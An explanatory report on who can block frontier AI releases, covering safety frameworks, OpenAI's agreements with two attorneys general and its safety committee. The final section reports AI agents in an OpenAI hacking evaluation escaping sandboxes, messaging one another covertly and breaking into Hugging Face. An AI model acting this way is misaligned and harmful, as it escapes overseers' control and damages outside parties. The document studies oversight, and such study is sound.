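# How outside bodies can change who may block an AI company's releases

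## Who decides on an AI release, and how an outsider can change that

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly decide for themselves when a new model is ready for use. They decide this for both external deployment, which gives customers or the public access, and internal deployment, in which the company's own staff and systems use the model. Governments, courts, investors and business partners sometimes want a different decision. An outside authority can block a release directly, or it can change who inside the company is able to block it. For example, it might insist that a board committee be given a veto before it consents to something the company needs. Changing who can block a release in this way is called a reallocation of decision power.

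An outside authority that blocks releases itself needs legal power over the product, enough technical knowledge to judge it, and the will to act again with every new model. Someone inside the company sees the test results earlier and can object before the model is released, but usually depends on the people making the release decision for their job and most of their information.

### A government stop

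An outside body, the US government, blocked access to two of Anthropic's models on Friday, June 12, 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public that week. Mythos 5 was the same underlying system with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic kept it to a restricted group of users because of its abilities in cyberattacks. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) traced the order to the Commerce Department, which had used its national-security powers over exports. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality.

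Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a possible way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. It considered the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written case. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system to vet advanced models before release. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but in a statement carried by Gulf News' *Anthropic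 pulls AI models over US security concerns*, it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that the department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on July 1.

The order worked as a block, since it took effect within hours and nobody at Anthropic could proceed despite it. But it came after the release, and it was blunt. Although it was about foreigners, it cut off Americans too. As Anthropic described it, the order did not change who at the company would decide on the next model.

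### What makes a veto

A veto is the power to stop a decision that others in the company want to make. A safety team that can only give advice, ask for more time or write a report does not have a veto, even if the company usually follows its advice. This distinction is easy to miss in company documents, where "review", "oversight" and "approval" may appear close together but give different powers.

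A body with the formal right to veto a release may be unable to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its central point is that a superior who knows less than a subordinate will often approve whatever the subordinate proposes, so the right to refuse changes little. Suppose a board committee hears of a launch the evening before, from a summary by the product team. The committee may have every right to refuse, but it has no independent grounds for doing so, and a refusal would set it against the whole company by morning. To use its veto, it needs time and standing as well as knowledge.

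A veto can also be subject to an override, which lets someone else lawfully go ahead after the veto holder has refused, as when a full board reverses its own committee. An outsider entrenches an existing internal power by making it hard for the company to withdraw, for instance by writing it into an agreement that a public official can enforce. Entrenchment creates no new right to refuse, but it may matter more than a new right would, because a veto that the company can abolish by amending its own policy lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

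Five features are enough to describe any arrangement of this kind and to compare it with others:

- The holder is the person or body with the power, and it makes a difference whether this is an executive, a committee of directors, a partner company or an outside appointee.
- Scope is the set of decisions the power reaches. A veto over public launches leaves internal use alone, and a veto that begins at a certain level of danger depends on who measures the danger.
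- Override covers who may proceed after a refusal, and whether they must give reasons or tell anyone.
- Appointment and removal determine how safely the holder can refuse. A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss on Friday has a weak hand on Thursday.
- Information means what the holder gets to see, how early, and whether it comes from anyone other than the people who want the release.

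### Who decides at the main developers

OpenAI describes its release procedure in unusual detail in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version). Developers publish such documents, commonly called safety frameworks, to state which risks they test for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides. At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests on a new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model may have reached a threshold of dangerous ability, for example in biology or cybersecurity, they also write a Safeguards Report on how the company would contain the risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of insiders, which can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The group also decides whether the procedure applies to a model when this is in doubt. The procedure also covers some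 systems that OpenAI uses only internally.

The advisory group cannot stop a release. Appendix B reserves every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, for "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership may decide without the group's participation, and the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The group is therefore strong on information but weak on the other four features. The board is above the chief executive and may reverse a decision or order a different course, acting through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI made the SSC an independent oversight committee in September 2024 (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024), and the SSC's power to halt a release now rests on more than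 company policy.

The framework is easier to change than the board. The advisory group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision procedure. The chief executive therefore has the final say, subject to the board, on the rules that describe the chief executive's own powers. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

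Later documents have added to this structure without replacing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, refers to Appendix B for deployment decisions. It adds that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee the risks for EU purposes. Material changes to the document go before the SSC and those directors "for oversight", wording that does not require their consent.

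In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The dispute affects who has authority over releases because OpenAI had created the team to drive the framework's research and monitoring, and an advisory group can judge only what somebody has measured.

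By November OpenAI was describing a stricter routine in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Under it, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it is released externally. OpenAI also said it had held back one model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is good evidence that someone at OpenAI can block a model, but weaker evidence about who can, because the post states only that the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC.

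At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly approved deployments under the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied from October 2024 until February 2026. They based their decisions on capability and safeguard reports, and the company informed its board and an outside trust. On paper, joint approval gives the officer something close to a veto. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, who has more standing than a compliance officer normally would, but also a founder's stake in the company's success.

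Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. More unusually, an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects some of its directors through a special class of stock. The trustees, five at the start, have no financial interest in the company. The arrangement provided for them to elect a majority of the board within about four years. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. On one reading of the law, a PBC's directors could already dismiss a chief executive for the public's sake, even if that hurt shareholders, as long as they had weighed both interests by a reasonable process. If so, the trust changes who picks the directors without giving the board any new power.

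The trust's influence is indirect, and no trustee can stop a launch. Since April 2026 the trust has been better able to find out what the company is doing. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy lets the trust request an external review of the company's risk reports, requires the trust's approval of Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and gives the trust regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). The trust's weak point is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend the arrangement without the trustees' agreement, as Anthropic disclosed when it announced the trust in 2023.

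Anthropic is also the clearest case of a company withdrawing a limit it had set for itself. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the scheme implicitly required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which Anthropic called "a comprehensive rewrite", took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the pledge to pause and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Commentators then disagreed about whether such promises had ever been meant to hold while competitors kept going. In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could still pause "in any circumstances in which we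 deem them appropriate".

Every company is already free to pause. The old text mattered because employees, customers and critics could cite it against a particular decision and ask why the company was not stopping. The company needed no outsider's consent to change it, because under the previous version the board approved amendments after consulting the trust, whose advice was not binding. The rewrite may be sensible, since a pause by one developer may only hand the lead to a less careful one, but one can still conclude that a company will drop a self-imposed limit once keeping it becomes expensive.

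Other developers have published less about who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with safety frameworks in December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a danger threshold only if an internal governance body finds the case for its safety adequate. The February 2025 version named several internal councils that could fill this role. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, left the choice to senior leaders, who could ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 assigned particular risks to designated "risk owners" among its staff. Google DeepMind's councils come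 nearest to having a veto. But each company appoints the people in these roles itself, and at Meta the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls a majority of shareholder votes, so a director has little room to refuse him.

### A veto shared by contract

OpenAI once gave another company a say over its releases. OpenAI (2023), an update on the company's safety practices for a summit in the United Kingdom, describes a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor and the main distributor of its models. The board approved decisions "by either party" to deploy models above a certain capability threshold, but its scope did not extend to training. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above the threshold, and OpenAI said that review provided lessons for the Preparedness Framework it was then drafting. OpenAI did not explain who sat on the board or what happened when the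 two companies disagreed.

In one respect the joint board was stronger than anything in OpenAI's own policies, because OpenAI could not lawfully abolish Microsoft's contractual right by itself. But both companies wanted to sell the models, and they could agree to relax the terms. In the only known test, Microsoft may have bypassed the board. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before the board had evaluated it. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) is a second-hand account, and one witness in a contested trial does not settle the matter. If she is right, the board failed because Microsoft already had the model on its own servers and could deploy it without asking for permission.

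It is unclear whether the board still exists. Appendix B of OpenAI's framework and the chapter on responsibilities in OpenAI's May 2026 document both omit it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has its own chapter on deployment decisions. The most likely reading is that each company now runs its own procedure, though neither document mentions an end to the joint one.

### What outsiders can use

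A contract is one of several ways an outsider can influence a company's decisions. They differ mainly in who can use them and what happens if the company breaks its commitments.

- An official whose consent a company needs for a merger or a restructuring can attach conditions to it, as two state attorneys general did with OpenAI in 2025.
- A legislature can pass a statute that obliges every company in an industry to give a named officer or committee the power to refuse.
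- A regulator that has caught a company in a violation can settle for a consent order, which binds the company for years and lets the regulator go to court over a breach.
- An investor or business partner can bargain for a right of approval in a contract, and can later bargain it away.
- Shareholders can sue directors for neglecting a danger and ask for changes to the board as part of the settlement.
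- A government can invite companies to sign a voluntary accord, as the White House did in September 2026, and then has publicity and its own goodwill as its only sanctions.

### Where the idea comes from

Lawyers developed the case for intervening in companies' internal decision-making half a century ago, with polluters and drug makers in mind. Christopher Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in *Where the Law Ends* (1975) that the law treated a corporation too much like a person who could be deterred by punishment. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine, while the manager who took the risk may have moved on, and the engineer who knew about it may have had no way to tell anyone who could act. In a new industry there may also be no rule yet, because the company knows about the hazard years before the legislature does.

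Stone therefore wanted the law to shape how a company makes decisions, as well as punish bad ones. He proposed directors with a public mandate, including special ones for companies with a record of violations or industries with a particular hazard. He also wanted the law to require certain offices within companies, set their powers, and specify what information had to be passed up and to whom. These proposals correspond closely to holder, appointment and information. Stone saw early that a board seat would be worth little if an outsider came to depend on management for everything he knew, so he wanted his public directors to have staff and access to the company's records.

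The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite considered what happens when management overrules the insider. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), he proposed that each company write its own detailed rules, fitted to its plants and products, and submit them to a regulator, which would approve them or send them back to be strengthened. Breaking the approved rules would then be a legal offense. An internal compliance group would do most of the inspecting, since it knew the business better than any government inspector and could visit more often. The state would audit the group and prosecute serious violations.

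The head of that group would have no absolute veto. Management could overrule a compliance directive, but the compliance head would then have to report the override to the regulator, and failing to do so would be a crime. This duty would discourage overrides, because managers would know that the regulator will hear of them and ask why. It would also protect the compliance head, or at least supply an answer to the charge of disloyalty, since staying silent would be a personal risk.

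Braithwaite set out the objections to his own scheme. Companies would draft rules that let them escape the spirit of the law, agencies would struggle to review so many separate rulebooks, and nobody could fully guarantee the independence of a compliance group on the company's payroll. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a chief executive who dislikes reports to the regulator can appoint a compliance head who never issues a directive worth overruling, which leaves nothing to report. The proposal works best where the compliance head has a professional reputation to lose and the regulator has enough staff to follow up on reports.

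AI developers write their own rules and staff their own review groups, which is the first half of the scheme. OpenAI's version lacks the reporting duty. The company promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, give employees a summary on request and publish its own reasons for major deployments, but Appendix B does not require anyone to tell a government when the chief executive goes against the group's advice.

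## The terms two attorneys general set for OpenAI's safety committee

When OpenAI announced a plan to restructure in December 2024, its Safety and Security Committee could already halt a release. In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would keep that power. It made the promise because it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, and either attorney general could have gone to court to try to stop the conversion.

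### Why OpenAI needed the officials not to object

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors and employees could earn from it, and kept control of it. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, the nonprofit's charitable assets consisted mainly of its stakes in that subsidiary. Restructuring the subsidiary therefore meant exchanging charitable assets for something else.

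State attorneys general police such exchanges. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state, wherever they are incorporated, including OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

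OpenAI was also in a hurry. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them conventional shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on near-term changes. OpenAI might therefore have lost that funding during a long lawsuit, even if it eventually won the case.

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with charitable projects in health care, education and science. The plan would also have removed most of the power the two attorneys general had over the business, because their authority runs through the nonprofit. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review that October, and she hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for it. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and former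 OpenAI employees, argued that giving up control would breach the directors' duty to the charity's beneficiaries.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by her office and that of California Attorney General Rob Bonta. Neither had to prove the extent of their powers in court, and OpenAI's lawyers chose not to dispute it while they were cooperating with both offices. A company with less to lose from delay might have challenged those powers.

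### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit had formally controlled the business since 2019, and in November 2023 its directors used that control to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. They also removed him and Greg Brockman, another founder, from the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman, and investors considered suing the directors. Within days the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive.

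OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit emerged "stronger than ever" because it added five independent directors in the following months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. But the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that since at least November 2023 OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled only formally. Critics attributed the staff's rebellion to employees' financial stakes, a claim OpenAI's lawyers called outrageous and unsupported.

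The employees' reason matters for any later veto. If they were protecting the value of their shares, they might also resist a committee that held back a lucrative model. If they were loyal to Altman personally, a delay to one product would probably bother them much less. Either way, the directors had the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. When OpenAI promised in 2025 that the nonprofit would "control" the new company, Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, therefore asked for details in *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* (2025): "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?"

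### What OpenAI promised California

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a 28-clause agreement dated October 27, relies on the nonprofit's ownership of Class N, a special class of shares in the new PBC. Under clause 2, only the holder of these shares appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.

Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that OpenAI's directors would not have to put the mission first unless the PBC's charter required it. Under clause 8 the charter does require it, but only on safety and security issues. On those issues the directors may consider only the mission, and the clause expressly excludes stockholders' financial interests. On all other issues they weigh the mission against other interests, including stockholders', as the directors of any PBC do.

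The wording of the mission therefore matters a great deal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filing. That does not change the directors' duty, because clause 3 ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not to the tax filing. But the mission can also support an argument for speed. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that clause 4 requires the PBC to publish, says that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A director who believes that a delay would put a more careless developer in the lead can vote for a release without considering shareholders' interests.

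The restructuring left the PBC a separate corporation with its own board, so a committee of the nonprofit's board would not normally be able to give it orders. Clause 9 keeps the SSC in the nonprofit and requires the two entities to sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee's authority goes back to a unanimous written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024, and covers oversight and review of safety and security practices in both the development and deployment of models. OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract and any material amendment "promptly", which appears to let it amend first and report afterwards.

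Under clause 11, the SSC can require safeguards, including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Without those words, an executive could answer the committee's objection by showing that the model had passed the tests in the Preparedness Framework, and management could narrow the committee's veto by raising the thresholds.

It is less clear whether the veto covers internal deployment. Clause 11 mentions halting a release, which most naturally means making a model available to outsiders. The broader language in clause 9 suggests the committee can also intervene earlier, but nobody outside can check the contract's wording. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, so a veto limited to public launches would have come too late to prevent it.

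Clause 10 requires the committee's chair to be a director of the nonprofit and bars the chair from being a director of the PBC. The first chair under the agreement is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He may observe all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He also receives the information that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get on safety and security. These rights make it hard for the PBC's board to settle a safety question without his knowledge. They are less useful against management, because the clause doesn't entitle him to test results that executives keep from the board.

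Clause 13 could fill that gap. It obliges the PBC to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could in principle use this right to obtain its own engineers to rerun a test, but the clause reserves no staff for the committee, so someone on the nonprofit's side has to request them.

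Under clause 14, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors had to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year.

The remaining clauses let California keep watch:

- Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year (clause 18).
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change in its mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California (clause 19). The attorney general can hire experts to review these transactions at the nonprofit's expense (clause 20).
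- Material changes to the SSC's authority also require advance notice, though clause 11 sets no number of days.
- Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (clause 24), and neither party can end the agreement without the other's written consent (clause 27).

OpenAI does not have to tell the attorney general when the SSC refuses a release, or when executives resist a refusal. The memorandum therefore lacks Braithwaite's proposed duty to report overrides. Clause 18 also does not list the SSC among the bodies whose members must be available for meetings. Bonta's office could ask OpenAI about such an event at a quarterly meeting, but it would first have to know that one had occurred.

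### Delaware's statement

Jennings set Delaware's terms in a Statement of No Objection, issued on October 28, 2025, which made her consent conditional on a list of commitments. California's terms are in a memorandum that Bonta's office and OpenAI both signed. The terms are nearly the same. Both include the mission-only rule, the SSC's place in the nonprofit, its power to halt releases regardless of thresholds, the chair's access to the PBC's board, and a second director who serves only the nonprofit. Only California requires notice before a headquarters moves.

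The second agreement is useful mainly because it gives another official a reason to enforce the same terms. A new attorney general in one state may lose interest, or may care more about OpenAI's jobs and taxes than about its caution. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs on OpenAI's contribution to the state's economy, and in clause 1 OpenAI agrees to keep its headquarters there.

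In Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, Jennings said she was "not shy" about filing a lawsuit. The report also said OpenAI had to add two independent members to the SSC. The actual terms are weaker, since the second director has to stay off the PBC's board but does not have to join the committee.

### Mostly old powers, made harder to remove

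The two agreements gave the SSC little it did not already have. The approval right in clause 9 is to be "consistent with current practice", and clause 11 provides that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. This is mostly entrenchment, in the terms used for the other cases. OpenAI's board had created the committee's powers by a vote and could have withdrawn them by another, but doing so now would also break a promise to the two attorneys general.

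Some of the terms were new, including the mission-only rule in the charter of an investor-owned PBC and the rule that keeps the safety committee's chair off the PBC's board. But the nonprofit as a whole lost power, because it had previously managed the entire business. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compared the old structure with OpenAI's first plan and the final result.

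| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Mission has no priority | Mission alone counts on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | Rights of a minority shareholder | Safety approvals and appointment of all directors |
| Attorneys general's reach | Through the nonprofit's control | Almost none over the business | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the two agreements |
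| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% as reported in 2023, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

Whether this was a good bargain depends on what it is compared with, as Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who works on the Not For Private Gain campaign, explained in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded in November 2025. He thought the result was clearly better than the December 2024 plan, hard to call a great deal compared with the structure it replaced, and bad compared with what OpenAI should have been. He most regretted that the nonprofit would no longer have sole control of AGI once OpenAI had built it. Microsoft's license, which previously excluded AGI, now includes it and runs to 2032.

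OpenAI's lawyers would reply that the old structure was not a real option. They pointed out that Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta up to $65 billion, and argued that a nonprofit unable to raise comparable sums would leave AGI to companies with no charitable mission. If they are right, a veto at a leading company is worth more than full control of one that has fallen behind. But OpenAI could use the same argument to justify loosening the nonprofit's control whenever investors ask for it.

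### Directors who sit on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, the nonprofit had eight directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. These seven included Altman, the chief executive, and the SSC's other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Three of the four people who could halt a release were therefore also directors of the company releasing the model.

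OpenAI defends the overlap in *Our structure*, where it says that shared directors help the mission and commercial success advance together and "avoid fragmented governance". The argument has some merit. A separate board that met the executives a few times a year would know less about the models, and its refusal to approve a release could start a fight like the one the nonprofit lost in 2023. Directors who have heard the commercial case and still refuse are harder to dismiss as ignorant outsiders. The nonprofit can also replace the PBC's directors at any time, so the chain of command is clear on paper.

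Critics answer that the chain of command only works if someone at the top is willing to use it. A person who votes for an ambitious launch schedule as a PBC director must then judge, as a nonprofit director, whether the same schedule serves humanity. Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's right to hire and fire them means almost nothing, because they would be supervising themselves. In that case, the right would mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Clause 21 requires annual training on the two sets of duties, but this seems a weak remedy for an ongoing conflict built into the structure.

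The independence rules do not solve this problem. Clause 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but it lets the PBC's board decide whether a director has a relationship that could compromise their judgment. A director can pass that test and still have strong reasons to want the PBC to grow.

Money could affect even a director who serves only the nonprofit. The nonprofit owns a warrant, a right to acquire more shares, which pays off if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would lead the SSC to favor speed. As worded, clause 8 forbids the committee to consider the warrant, because the nonprofit is itself a stockholder. But a director could describe the same money as future grants for curing diseases, which sounds similar to the mission.

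On the design alone, the critics have the stronger argument. OpenAI could have kept its directors informed by letting nonprofit-only directors observe the PBC's board, as Kolter does, without making them responsible for its business. Clause 14 moves one seat in that direction. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. The overlap has not made the committee entirely passive, since Kolter has testified that it formally requested two delays.

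### An unpublished contract and a special class of shares

OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right or the September 2024 written consent that defines the committee's authority, and it has not publicly explained what counts as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026) concluded that outsiders therefore do not know what the committee may approve in practice. A cyberattack tool would surely count as a safety and security matter, but a chatbot that encourages dependence in lonely users might not, and it is unclear whether a contract with the military would.

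The vagueness could help either the committee or OpenAI's managers. If the committee decides what the words mean, it could claim authority over almost any release. The PBC's managers could instead keep a difficult decision away from the committee by calling it a product question, if the contract leaves the definition to the PBC. The attorneys general are entitled to see the contract and can tell which of these is closer to the truth, but employees, journalists and investors have never read it, so they cannot hold OpenAI to its terms.

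Enforcement depends mostly on the two attorneys general, who can sue over a breach of the agreements or use their older powers over charities if the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties. According to Whitmer, shareholders with at least 2 percent of the stock could also sue if the PBC's directors put profit ahead of safety. Few shareholders of that size would want to win such a case. Arroyo (2026), in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*, reports that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, argued in court that OpenAI had betrayed its mission by changing to a for-profit business, and lost. The memorandum sets no fines, so California would have to ask a judge for a remedy, and a company can release a model long before a judge rules.

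If the nonprofit gave up its Class N shares, it could no longer appoint the PBC's directors, and it would lose its right under clause 7 to block changes to the part of the charter that contains the mission-only rule. The memorandum doesn't make the SSC's approval contract depend on the shares, so the contract might survive, but the committee would then be enforcing it against a board chosen by others. Under clause 2, the nonprofit's board decides whether to give up the shares. The attorney general would probably get 21 days' notice, since giving them up would amount to a change of control, and would then have to sue or let it happen.

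Shareholders, as well as the nonprofit, already have some power over the PBC's board. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit uses its 26 percent to oppose a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. Shareholders are therefore unlikely to overrule the nonprofit today, but every new issue of shares that reduces its percentage makes it easier for them to do so.

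A stock market listing would bring in many more shareholders with no interest in delays. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract would survive a listing. If the listing required new classes of shares with a vote on directors, the nonprofit would generally have to approve them in writing under clause 7. Most of the directors voting on that approval would also sit on the board of the company going public.

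## What OpenAI's safety committee did in its first year

The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee has used its power is the sworn testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, on May 12, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk v. Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript, in which he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and the wait had delayed the model anyway. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

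### Two delays without names or dates

The public does not know which models Kolter meant. Even with the transcript, Not For Private Gain could not determine when or why the committee had asked for the delays.

Both delays may well have come before the agreements with the attorneys general. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported that, as of September 2024, OpenAI's leaders had to brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved. When Kolter testified, the committee had held that power for about twenty months, including about thirteen before the October 2025 agreements. His testimony therefore cannot show that the agreements changed what the committee did. If both delays came earlier, the agreements entrenched a practice that already worked,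 which is a respectable result. If they came later, the agreements may have made the committee more willing to delay releases.

In July 2025, Altman publicly postponed an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, about a week before its planned launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he said the team needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas. Aidan Clark, who led the research, pointed out that OpenAI could not withdraw the model once it was out. Altman presented the delay as the team's own decision, and nothing public connects it to the safety committee, although such a committee has the most reason to ask for time before a release that nobody can reverse.

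Kolter said "requested", although the committee is entitled to require a delay. The lack of pushback could mean executives accept the committee's authority and see no point in arguing. It could also mean the committee asked only for delays that executives didn't much mind or had half expected. An outsider can't tell which, because a veto is tested only when the people it binds badly want to go ahead. Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI "compliant" with the clause on halting releases because of this testimony. The grade seems fair but easy to earn, since OpenAI complies with that clause as long as nobody obstructs the committee.

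The informal delays may be better evidence of how the committee works. A director can delay a launch by asking for another set of test results, without accusing anyone of recklessness. This works only if the product team waits for the committee to finish, and Kolter's account suggests that the teams did. It also suggests that the committee does much of its work at the final review, shortly before a launch.

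Days after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee was concerned with existential dangers and also with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that widely used AI raises. The article's examples ranged from help with weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. By Kolter's description, the committee's power would cover a chatbot that encourages dependence, though the unpublished contract may be narrower.

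### What staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested OpenAI's oversight when no launch was planned. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from the internet, without the safeguards used in its commercial products. About 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on their own, escaped the sandboxes, and around 700 of them took part in the break-in.

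OpenAI published its own account on August 26. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and Not For Private Gain drew on it and on other disclosures for the following dates:

- On May 12, agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed such messages that month but did not understand their significance.
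- By May 26, models under test had reached the open internet through a software flaw. An internal team noticed this too.
- On June 27, the staff handling the problem traced suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it, and wiped the message board in the course of repairs without meaning to.
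- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the hacking evaluations.
- Over the weekend of July 11, the agents attacked Hugging Face.
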